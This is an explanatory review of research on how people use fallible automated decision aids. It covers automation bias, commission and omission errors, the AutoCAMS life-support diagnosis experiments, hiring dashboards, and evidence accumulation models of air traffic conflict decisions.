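# How AI tools change the way people carry out tasks and the information they decide on

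## How people regulate a task and where an AI tool enters it

Many AI tools are decision aids, which supply a recommendation, a score, a mark or a warning and leave a person to decide what to do with it. For example, a hiring program gives each applicant a score, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. A monitoring program detects a fault and issues a warning, and an operator decides whether to shut the machine down.

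How well this works depends partly on how often the aid is right and partly on what the person does differently once the aid is there. The recruiter may read the scores first and the application letters afterwards, read only the letters of applicants near the cut-off, or stop reading letters. Each of these is a different task strategy, meaning a selection and order of steps, and the recruiter would catch different mistakes in the scores with each one. Psychologists and engineers began studying such changes in process plants and aircraft cockpits decades before current AI, and most of the concepts come from that work.

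### A task as a feedback loop

*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes a technician who keeps an industrial oven at temperature. The technician reads the thermometer and observes how the oven behaves, which is the input function of a control loop. The reference function is the target temperature they have in mind, with some tolerance around it. When the reading differs from the target, they turn a dial, open a vent or change the fuel flow to correct the temperature, and then read the thermometer again. These adjustments are the output function. An automatic controller goes through the same loop with a sensor, a setpoint and a heater, so the same terms can describe both the person and the machine.

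Powers's theory treats behaviour as the control of perception, meaning that people act to bring what they perceive to the value they want. In *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, Powers (1993) warned behavioural scientists against reading the loop as stimulus and response, in which the temperature drops and the technician reacts. He pointed out that the "input" in an engineer's diagram of a control system is the reference, the value that the user wants, and has nothing to do with the senses. Carver and Scheier (1982), in *Control theory*, proposed control theory as a framework for personality, social, clinical and health psychology, and described loops on several levels, in which goals regulate action and emotion.

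Nobody can predict what a person will do with a decision aid's output without knowing the person's goal, or reference. A reading of 190 degrees, for example, calls for more heat if the target is 200 and less if the target is 180. People also act on what they perceive, which may be wrong. A technician with a faulty thermometer may adjust the heat without making a mistake and still ruin the batch, because they are keeping the reading at 200 rather than the actual temperature.

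Holding one temperature takes one loop with one goal, but most work involves many loops and goals. German work psychologists, including Winfried Hacker, Michael Frese and Dieter Zapf, developed action regulation theory for such work. Action regulation is the way a person sets goals, takes in feedback, plans and corrects their own actions while doing a task. Zapf (1993) explains that the core of the theory is a hierarchy of goals and plans. Windlinger, in *Action Regulation Theory*, traces the theory's basic unit to a model from 1960, the test-operate-test-exit loop. A person tests whether the situation matches the plan, operates on it if it does not, tests again, and exits once the two match. Each "operate" step can contain another complete loop. For the technician, producing a sound batch includes holding the oven at 200 degrees, which includes opening a vent a quarter turn. People plan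 only roughly at first and fill in the details as they reach each sub-goal. They can also correct a disturbance at the level where it occurs, so a stuck vent changes the technician's next few movements but not the goal for the batch.

The levels differ in how much thought they take. *Algorithmic management and human-centered task design* (Röttgen, Herbig and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with cycling. Riding a bicycle needs no conscious attention. Following the usual route to work draws on a stored plan, which the rider adapts to the situation. Finding a way through an unknown town requires conscious goals and plans. Windlinger notes that this kind of thinking is laborious and proceeds one step at a time. A decision aid can move a task from one level to another. For example, an operator who used to reason their way to a diagnosis may come to press, as a matter of routine, whichever button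 the message names.

Whether that is a loss depends on what else the job contains. Hacker's standard for well-designed work is the complete task, in which a person sets goals, plans, acts and receives feedback, using all three levels. Attaching the same car part over and over is an incomplete task. Röttgen and colleagues apply the theory to software that manages workers and expect mixed effects. People would have less room to regulate their own work, but they would also face fewer of the obstacles and uncertainties that make work stressful.

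### Where a tool can enter the loop

Schrills and Franke use the three functions to classify how a machine can take part in a person's task. First, a tool can change what the person perceives. In emergency care, for example, an algorithm may predict from health data what resources a patient will need, while the staff know that the patient does not speak the language and will need more, so neither the algorithm nor the staff have all the relevant information. In Schrills and Franke's model, input adequacy means that the person and machine together have enough information for the task and that this information is sufficiently correct. Machine learning makes this harder to judge because the system first selects, combines and filters the data, so the user sees an estimate of the situation rather than raw data.

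A tool can also change the goal of a task or the standard for judging it. A score for job applicants contains somebody's definition of a good applicant, which the recruiter may not share. Schrills and Franke give the example of a classifier for moderating an online community that rewards terse, punitive replies, while the community's manager wants to mentor newcomers. They use the term "reference consonance" for a good fit between person and tool, in which their aims and procedures may differ but do not contradict each other.

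The remaining place where an AI tool can enter a task is the action itself. "High tariff now" on a household energy display is accurate, but the user still has to work out a response. The user can act directly on a suggestion to run the dishwasher at 22:00 and save an estimated €0.34. The model's term for this is output operativity, which exists when the person and the machine can each act in a way that benefits the task.

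One message can enter at all three places. "Oven too hot, close vent 2" gives a state, applies a standard for what is too hot and names an action. A technician who simply closes the vent skips reading the thermometer, recalling the tolerance and choosing among the dials. That may be the help a busy technician needs, but it also skips the steps that could have revealed an error in the message.

People sometimes notice that an aid leaves something out and make up for it. Schrills and Franke cite users of COVID-19 exposure apps, whose risk scores were typically based on signal strength, the length of the contact and an assumption about infectiousness. Users also considered factors missing from the score, such as whether they had worn masks or met indoors. In the model, this is a small corrective loop inside the larger one. That explanation is plausible but post hoc, since it applies new terms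 to other researchers' existing findings. Schrills and Franke present the model as a conceptual framework and a design heuristic, not a validated theory. They leave open whether the three qualities are separate, whether they predict behaviour better than established concepts do, and how to measure them. Researchers can therefore use the model to locate where a tool acts on a task, but not yet to predict whether a given tool will make its users check more or less.

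### Looking at a cue and giving it weight

A cue is any piece of information that a person can use to judge a situation, such as a gauge reading, a shadow on an image or a risk score. An aid may change information sampling, which is which cues a person looks at, in what order and for how long. Or it may change cue weight, which is how strongly a cue affects the final judgement. An observer may be unable to tell which of the two has changed. Suppose the oven's display recommends more heat while a separate gauge suggests the oven is hot enough. One technician adds heat without looking at the gauge. Another reads the gauge, decides that the display is probably right, and also adds heat. Mounting the gauge next to the display might help the first technician, but it would do little for the second, who had already taken the reading into account.

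Researchers therefore need different measurements. Eye tracking, or a record of the screens that a person opened, shows which cues they sampled, although people can look at a cue and take nothing in. To estimate a cue's weight, researchers can vary it, hold the others constant and see how far the judgement moves. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that making process plant operators keep a log does not reliably make them pay attention, because a person can copy down numbers without registering what they are.

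Checking every cue also takes time and attention that other parts of the job need. People trade effort against accuracy when they choose a strategy, and a shortcut that is nearly always right may well be the sensible choice. Windlinger describes what the psychologist Robert Hockey called compensatory control, in which people under strain put extra effort into the goals that matter most and neglect the others. They could easily neglect to check an aid that has been right all morning. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency, which here means monitoring an automated system too little. Complacency occurred when manual tasks competed with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

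### Automation bias

The best-known name for this kind of problem, automation bias, comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline-type pilots in simulated flights. They defined the term as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a rule of thumb). The definition concerns how a person reaches a decision, so someone can show automation bias and still be right when the aid is right. When the aid is wrong, the person can make an omission error, which is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. They can also make a commission error, which is following the aid's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite other information that contradicts it. Reliance is a broader and more neutral term for acting on a tool's output, whether that output is right or wrong.

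*Automation*, Skitka's final report on a research programme for NASA, describes an experiment that shows how an automated aid can both help and hinder people. Eighty students simulated flying by using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. At the same time, they watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight trials. Half the students also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

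Across all 100 events, the students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses, against 83.68 for those without it, so for many purposes the aid was worth having. The total does not show that the aided students were much worse at catching the six events the aid failed to announce. They missed 2.44 of the six on average, while the unaided students missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average.

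Too much trust in the aid does not seem to explain this, because the students estimated that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map did make more errors of both kinds, but this is a correlation among 39 people and is weak evidence of cause.

Skitka tested whether the students who followed wrong instructions had failed to look at the gauges or had looked and discounted them. Seventy other students imagined piloting an aircraft with two engines, in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They were given both messages and the reliability of each source, so they did not have to check the gauges themselves. They then chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the situation. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges)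 to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but they mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that commission errors come from a failure to check, and that people do not generally discount what they have seen. This seems a fair inference for gauges with a stated reliability. It is less secure for work in which people have to interpret the cues, such as judging an application letter, because recruiters aren't told how reliable the letter is.

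In another experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested ways to reduce both kinds of error. Neither kind changed measurably with a second crew member, with the word "Verify" beside every instruction, or with training that taught the students they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error to students reduced only commission errors, from 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59.

These were students doing a fairly simple task, and the pattern is not universal. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) used the same definition of automation bias in a hiring experiment with 260 participants, some of whom received applicant scores with an ethnic bias. When asked directly, about 60% of this group had not noticed the bias. Yet the group as a whole changed more of the scores than the participants with unbiased ones did, so some correction took place.

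### How a tool changes the rest of the task

Bainbridge argued that a machine cannot take over one step of a task without changing the others. She wrote about plants that run themselves under normal conditions and need an operator when something unusual happens. A designer who automates everything they can leaves the operator with an arbitrary set of tasks, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

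The oven technician in this position has several difficulties. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Physical skills fade without use, so a technician who has monitored for long enough is a beginner again, and has to take over just when the process is behaving strangely. The technician also lacks an overview of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive in the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a monitor who must act at once has had no such preparation. Automatic control can also hide the fault. If the oven door starts to leak, the controller adds heat, and the temperature stays on target until there is no more heat to add.

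Watching more closely helps little. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a source where very little happens. She also called the monitor's task impossible when a plant installs a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can. The person monitoring it cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

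She argues from plant experience and earlier studies, not from an experiment of her own, and her argument applies most directly to machines that run for long stretches unaided. A decision aid that leaves every case to a person takes over less of the task, but she has doubts about advice too. Operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the sequence themselves, and they get no practice in working it out. She also mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer.

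Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, turned this into a general objection to a common way of planning automation, in which a designer uses lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" (the "MABA-MABA" of the title) to assign each step to one or the other. They argue that such a division cannot work because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the same adaptability is what makes training, procedures and automation work at all. The objection can go too far, though. Some tasks can pass to a machine with no overt impact on the operator, according to *To automate or not to automate* (2023), so how much any particular job changes has to be measured.

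### What human control requires

Human control is a person's ability to notice that an automated system is going wrong and to change the outcome. A job description or a legal duty of oversight can give someone the authority to intervene without giving them the ability to do so. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias erodes this ability.

To verify a tool's output, a person needs information that does not come from the tool. A second display does not provide it if both displays take their data from the same sensor. The person also needs time. Bainbridge thought operators could shut a process down manually if it could be left for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she saw no alternative to a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences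 of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

Control also requires skill, because people must be able to interpret the information and use the time they have. Bainbridge suggested that operators do a short period of hands-on work in every shift, or else practice on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

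Finally, people need a reason to look. Skitka's students had accurate gauges, and a gauge stayed in its red zone for ten seconds if nobody responded. They were also capable of doing the task, since students without an aid caught nearly all of the six critical events. Students with the aid had the same gauges, time to respond and training on the task, but for most events they no longer needed to watch the gauges to respond. Ordering them to verify did not make them resume watching. Learning about the two kinds of error made students less likely to follow a wrong instruction, but none of the remedies Skitka tried reduced the number of events they missed when the aid gave no warning.

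## Fault diagnosis in a simulated life-support plant

Skitka concluded that people follow wrong advice because they fail to check it, but the students in that experiment received all the information without having to look for it. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this explanation more directly by recording what people looked at before they accepted the advice. The group used AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two of the experiments.

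The simulated system keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range by itself until something breaks. Nine malfunctions can occur, all in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, such as a blocked valve, a leak or a defective sensor. When one occurs, a red alarm comes on and a clock starts. The operator has to work out which fault it is and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator usually controls the affected part by hand. If the operator chose the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and the manual work continues. Meanwhile, the operator has to write down the carbon dioxide level once a minute and click on a "communication link" icon that appears about twice a minute.

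A decision aid called AFIRA diagnoses the fault as soon as the alarm comes on. To check the diagnosis, the operator can click on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph, which displays its values for ten seconds. Checking therefore takes a little effort, and the computer logs every reading the operator opens.

### Counting the necessary readings

Manzey and colleagues first worked out which steps an operator must take to be certain of the diagnosis for each fault. The simplest faults require two readings, and others require three or four. The most complex require two readings and two interventions in the system, because two different faults would otherwise look the same. The researchers then measured verification as the share of the required steps that the operator completed between the alarm and the first repair order.

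In an invented example, the aid reports a blocked oxygen valve when the oxygen supply is actually leaking. Both faults reduce the oxygen in the cabin and the flow through the valve, but only a leak drains the tank. The operator also needs the nitrogen flow to rule out a third fault. One operator opens the cabin oxygen graph, the oxygen flow, the nitrogen flow and the temperature graph. The temperature graph is unnecessary, so the operator has checked three of the four necessary readings, or 75%. The missing reading is the tank level, the only one that contradicts the aid's diagnosis. If the same operator opened every necessary reading for five other faults, the average across all six would be about 96%. A high average can therefore hide a failure to check the reading that would reveal the aid's error.

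As the participants gained experience with the aid, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. They had mostly learned which readings they could do without. Because the measure separates the two kinds of reading, it shows this change more accurately than a count of clicks, which would have made the participants look increasingly careless.

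### The first wrong diagnosis

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students learned to diagnose the faults by hand on one day and worked through five 40-minute blocks on another. Fourteen never had the aid. The other 42 had one of three versions of it in blocks two to four. One version gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the most automated version also carried out the actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The experimenters told all 42 that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses.

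While the aid was right, students using any version of it chose the correct repair on the first try in nearly every case, compared with about 91% of cases for those working by hand. They also found the fault faster and reported less workload. The most automated version brought the largest gains. Its users took an average of 20.9 seconds to order the right repair, compared with about 28 seconds for users of the other two, although all three versions gave the same diagnosis. Users of the most automated version probably saved some of this time by checking less. On the most complex faults, they tended to open the readings but skip the interventions that would have shown whether the diagnosis was right.

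After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students using the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, which is a commission error. The rate did not differ reliably across the three versions of the aid (36% to 50%). Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. Over all 19 faults, students with the aid still made more correct first repairs, roughly 18.6 each against 17.3 for manual work. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong repair does and on whether the aid fails on the most important faults.

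In the last block, everyone worked by hand again. The students who had used the aid diagnosed faults as well as they had at the start, and faster. The only sign of lost skill was that the group whose aid had carried out the actions became slightly worse at keeping oxygen within range, while users of the other two versions improved with practice.

### Opening a reading without using it

Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong.

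According to the logs, students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the second group kept checking the readings but had stopped paying attention to them, an effect they call "looking-but-not-seeing". The timing alone cannot establish this, because anyone who notices a contradiction is likely to linger over it. The longer looks may be a result of noticing the error rather than the reason for it.

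The second experiment tested the idea more directly, with 88 other engineering students and only the most automated version of the aid. According to *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The student then had to report what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and how the critical values compared.

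Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened everything needed to check it. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could give no clear reason. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had a similar gap in their recall.

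Four people are weak evidence for a new kind of error, and the questions tested memory as well as attention. The three students may have read the low flow as normal because they expected it to be normal. Or they may have read it correctly and misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis. Either way, the reading was on the screen and did not change the decision.

The result supports Skitka's finding that people rarely overrule the evidence knowingly, but it weakens the conclusion that commission errors come from failing to look. That explains only 13 of the 29 commission errors in the two experiments. Forcing operators to open every necessary reading before ordering a repair could have prevented at most those 13, and perhaps fewer, since some of these operators might also have opened the readings without taking them in.

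### What experiencing a failure changes

The second experiment also tested whether people check differently after the aid has given them a wrong diagnosis. For half of the 88 students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All 88 received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

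Manzey and colleagues compared how thoroughly the two groups in the longer session checked the readings. Students with the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and those without it opened 92.0%. That gap looks small compared with the fourfold difference in errors. The early failure may also have led students to take in more of what they opened, which these percentages would not show. However, they did not spend measurably longer on each diagnosis.

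The students' trust in the aid dropped sharply after the early failure and then rose slowly as the aid kept being right, but their checking stayed nearly complete throughout. Someone who asked them only about trust would have thought the lesson of that failure was wearing off.

The researchers expected two feedback loops. In the first, correct advice raises trust, so people check less, and when nothing bad happens they check less still. In the second, a failure lowers trust and people check more again. They found good evidence for the second loop, but the first appeared in the trust ratings and hardly in behaviour. Students did not measurably reduce their checking of the necessary readings over the session, and those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made no more errors than those who had seen five.

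People seem to learn lessons from a failure that are specific to that kind of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 23 engineering students on a similar version of the task. For about half of them, the aid stayed silent on two of the ten faults during training. The rest were only told that the aid could fail. In the test that followed, the students who had experienced the silent failures opened about 19 readings a minute while no alarm was on, compared with about 14 for the others. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18% of them overlooked it too, compared with 80% of the students who had only been warned. At the second miss, the figures were 18% and 22%, so the warned students had apparently learned the same lesson from a single failure during the test.

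None of this carried over to the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis, and when the aid finally named the wrong fault, 74% of all the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had opened all the necessary readings. In this study, though, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked more on earlier faults, opening 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

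In an earlier experiment by the group, with 24 participants, the aid instead gave wrong diagnoses during training. Bahner and colleagues report that these participants then checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but looked at the system no more often when no alarm was on. Operators who need to guard against both wrong diagnoses and failures to raise an alarm probably have to experience both in training.

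All these participants were students who had learned the task within days. Ignorance of the task is unlikely to explain the errors in the second experiment, because Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only those who passed a 45-minute test of manual diagnosis. A more serious limit is that nobody in the second experiment used the aid for more than about two hours, whereas a plant operator may see correct diagnoses for months. Over that time, checking might decline much further and the effect of one early failure might fade. Manzey and colleagues also think their sessions may understate how much manual skill people lose.

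### Checking applicants instead of gauges

Recruiters have no fixed set of readings, like the plant's tank levels, that proves an applicant suits a job. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) therefore planted errors in a hiring dashboard and recorded how far people checked the information behind its scores. The 93 participants acted as human resources staff. Nine in ten were full-time students, most of them in psychology. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants.

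The dashboard opened on a page that rated all ten applicants. The next levels showed a profile of each applicant, then more detailed pages on education, abilities and personality, and finally a transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could discover these errors only by going beyond the first page. Kupfer and colleagues measured checking by the time spent, clicks made and pages viewed at each level. A higher figure means that participants looked more, but not necessarily in the right place, because these measures don't show what share of the necessary information they checked.

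Every participant read a description of the dashboard, and the control group read nothing else. The error-awareness group also read how the software produced its ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. The responsibility group also read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that the decision was theirs, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

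| Average per participant | Control | Error-awareness | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Chatbot transcripts visited, second job | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Seconds on transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

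The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking. For the first job, the warned group visited nearly twice as many detailed pages as the control group. For the second, they spent more time on the chatbot transcripts and made more clicks and page visits there. The effect was inconsistent, with reliable differences in four of 18 comparisons. Three of those four involved the transcripts, where the planted errors were not visible.

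The responsibility instruction did not reliably change any of the measures, although participants who received it agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate them, so an instruction adds little. With about 30 people in each group, the researchers could also have missed a small effect.

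Neither instruction led people to choose better applicants. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five. People who visited more of the detailed pages chose better, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second, but this may be because careful people both visit more pages and choose better. The warned group rated their own decisions higher than the control group did (4.26 against 3.72 on a five-point scale), although their choices were not measurably better.

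Kupfer and colleagues consider students a reasonable stand-in for inexperienced recruiters, but their participants had only ten applicants to read about and no other work to do. A recruiter with hundreds of applications and other work has more reason to stop at the first page. The Berlin students had all received a warning much like the one in this experiment, and many still followed the aid the first time it was wrong. Kupfer and colleagues therefore propose going beyond a warning, by building deliberate errors into hiring software and pointing out the ones that users overlook, but they did not test this. If failure training is as specific in hiring as it was in AutoCAMS, recruiters who had caught only overrated applicants might still miss underrated ones.

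## Air traffic conflict detection with a fallible aid

The logs from the simulated life-support plant recorded which readings people opened, but not how strongly a reading or the aid's advice affected the decision. Researchers can estimate this from response times. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) did so in *Automated decision aids* to study when an aid serves as an advisor and when it takes control of the decision. Participants judged whether two aircraft would fly too close to each other. The researchers compared a manual condition (no aid) with aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time.

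### Judging whether two aircraft will conflict

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, the same group (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues) had already studied this kind of decision with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Twenty-four psychology students and community volunteers each made 2,400 decisions over two days.

On each trial, two aircraft flew towards a point where their paths crossed. The display gave their speeds and altitudes, a distance scale, and a line showing where each aircraft would be in one minute. All the aircraft flew at 37,000 feet, so participants had to work out whether the two would reach the crossing at nearly the same time. A conflict meant passing within five nautical miles. There were no borderline cases, because conflicting pairs came within 1.5 miles of each other and safe pairs stayed at least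 8.5 miles apart. Participants had eight seconds to press a key.

Each aircraft had "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF" beside it in the aided blocks, and a row of meaningless symbols in the manual blocks. The screen showed everything needed to check the advice, so checking took no clicks. The researchers also matched the speeds and distances across the two conditions so they could compare similar problems with and without advice.

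Participants answered 94% of trials correctly when the aid was right and 73% when it was wrong, compared with 89% of the matched manual trials in both cases. Correct answers took about as long with right advice (2.08 seconds) as without advice (2.03 seconds), but they took longer when the advice was wrong (2.48 seconds, compared with 2.02 on the matched manual trials).

Since the aid was wrong on only a tenth of trials, these averages work out at about 92% correct overall, slightly better than the 89% people achieved alone or the 90% they would have achieved by copying the aid. In calculating a bonus, however, the experimenters penalised accepting wrong advice nine times as heavily as rejecting right advice. Under that rule, someone who ignored the aid and was as accurate as people working alone would have scored higher than the average aided participant. People who gained more accuracy from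 right advice also tended to lose more from wrong advice, with a correlation of 0.79.

In the later experiment with two aids, Strickland and colleagues also found that participants were more accurate with right advice, made more errors with wrong advice, and answered more slowly when they resisted wrong advice. The 75% aid had smaller effects on choices and response times than the 95% aid, and participants trusted it less.

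### Two totals racing to a threshold

Accuracy and average response time can be hard to interpret. In *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone who is slow but accurate. This person may want a lot of evidence before answering, or may process the information well but be slow to press the key.

An evidence accumulation model can separate these explanations. It treats a decision as a race between two running totals, one for each answer. As a person watches the display, signs that the aircraft will meet add to the "conflict" total, and signs that they will miss each other add to the "no conflict" total. The person gives the answer whose total reaches a threshold first. A total that starts at k and grows by v per second reaches a threshold of b after (b − k)/v seconds. The response time is the length of the race plus the time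 needed to take in the display and press the key.

Strickland's group used a version called the linear ballistic accumulator, in which each total grows at a steady rate during a trial. The starting points and rates vary randomly between trials, so the total for the wrong answer sometimes reaches the threshold first. Raising the threshold makes people slower but more accurate, because random differences in starting point then matter less.

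Nobody can observe these totals directly, so the researchers look for the rates, thresholds and other values that best reproduce both a person's right and wrong answers and the whole spread of their response times.

### How advice enters the race

An aid can influence the race by slowing the total for the answer it advises against, which the researchers call inhibition, or by adding to the total for the answer it recommends, which they call excitation. Only excitation can produce an answer by itself. If a person took in nothing from the display, inhibition would have no growth to slow, but enough excitation could still carry a total to the threshold, so the aid would be making the decision instead of advising on it.

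The following example uses invented numbers. Two aircraft are in conflict, both totals start at zero, and the threshold is 1. In the last three rows, the aid wrongly advises "no conflict".

| Effect of the advice | Right answer, growth per second | Wrong answer, growth per second | Winner and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1.0 | 0.8 | Right, 1.00 seconds |
| Slows the right answer slightly | 0.9 | 0.8 | Right, 1.11 seconds |
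| Slows the right answer more | 0.7 | 0.8 | Wrong, 1.25 seconds |
| Adds to the wrong answer | 1.0 | 1.1 | Wrong, 0.91 seconds |

In the second row, the person resists the wrong advice but takes longer to do so, as participants did in both experiments. Inhibition also explains why right advice improved accuracy without making people faster. It slows the wrong answer, so people choose the right one more often, but the right answer's total grows no faster than before. Excitation, by contrast, should speed up answers that agree with the aid.

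Strickland and colleagues measured the two effects by comparing the estimated rates on aided trials with those on matched manual trials. A higher rate for the recommended answer indicates excitation, and a lower rate for the other answer indicates inhibition. With the 90% aid, they found strong inhibition and only a little excitation. The thresholds barely changed, so general caution does not explain the slower answers. Inhibition weakened somewhat in the second session but remained substantial.

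### When the aid takes over

The experiment with two aids tested whether the way people use advice depends on the aid's reliability. Strickland and colleagues found that people used the 75% reliable aid mainly as an advisor, but counted the 95% reliable aid's advice directly as evidence. The more reliable aid therefore affected decisions more strongly and in a different way. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which people rely largely on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are and begin to use excitation when it is better.

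A rough calculation shows why this could be sensible. Suppose a person working alone is right 89% of the time, as in the 90% experiment, and their errors are unrelated to the aid's. When the two disagree, an aid that is 95% accurate is right about 70% of the time, and one that is 75% accurate only about 27%. Deferring to the better aid is therefore usually correct, but the person is right in the other 30% of disagreements, and someone who always defers can no longer catch the aid's errors.

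How directly people counted the advice also correlated with their trust in the aid. Strickland and colleagues suggest that trust affects decisions in this way, though a correlation cannot show that the trust came first. People may also miss changes in an aid's reliability. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* raises the possibility that busy operators stop tracking an aid's performance and rely on their earlier judgement of it.

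Although a good aid influences people more strongly, they may still not get its full benefit. According to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), people tend to underuse diagnostic aids, so their performance typically falls short of the best possible level, and they use aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful. Someone can follow wrong advice more often when it comes from a good aid than from a poor one, and still reject too much of the good aid's correct advice.

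### What choices and response times can reveal

The model helps to identify which part of a decision changed. For example, *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* compared advice from an AI system with advice from a human and found that evidence accumulated at the same rate for both. Acceptance rates alone could not have shown whether a difference came from the accumulation rate or the threshold.

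However, researchers would still need eye tracking to tell whether a person with a slow rate gave the aircraft's speeds little weight or barely looked at them. A general loss of attention is less likely, because correct advice from the 90% aid did not slow correct answers. But people might still search less for evidence against the advice.

Different models can also fit the same answers. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of research on traffic decisions, describes two accumulator designs that could not be told apart from choices and response times alone. People's confidence ratings supported the design with a single accumulator that kept gathering evidence after the decision. In the air traffic work, a reviewer suggested that people might read the advice first and give the recommended answer a head start. Strickland and colleagues tested a version of the model with this head start and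 found no support for it, but they could only rule out the alternatives they tried.

A close fit also does not prove that people decide in one continuous race. Boag and colleagues cite simulations in which standard models fitted multi-stage decisions well. They take this as a sign that the models are robust, and the estimates did remain sensible. But it also means the model might fit just as well if a controller read the advice, inspected the aircraft and then reconsidered.

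Fitting the model requires many decisions from each person, and workplaces can rarely supply that many. Strickland and colleagues suggest looking instead for the pattern they associate with inhibition, in which correct advice improves accuracy, while wrong advice reduces it and slows people down. Participants in their experiment judged one pair of aircraft at a time and had no other work, so the balance between inhibition and excitation may differ in a real control room.

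### Showing the aid's reasoning or its confidence

A person who knows that an aid is right 75% of the time still has to work out which of its recommendations are wrong. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested whether people could identify the errors more easily if they saw the aid's reasoning or its confidence. In a simulation, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had to consider travel time, fuel consumption, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain. An aid that was right 75% of the time recommended one of the vehicles.

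For half the missions, the display showed only how much importance the aid gave each factor. For the other half, it also showed how the aid had calculated each vehicle's scores. If the aid left out rain that affected a vehicle's fuel consumption, for example, the rain symbol was missing from the fuel graph, so an attentive person could find the error.

With the fuller display, students accepted about 91% of the right advice, up from about 86%. They also decided faster and reported less workload. Overall accuracy rose by about four percentage points, almost entirely because students accepted more of the right advice. They rejected 73% of the wrong advice with the fuller display and 72% without it, so the visible errors in the calculations apparently did little to help them reject it.

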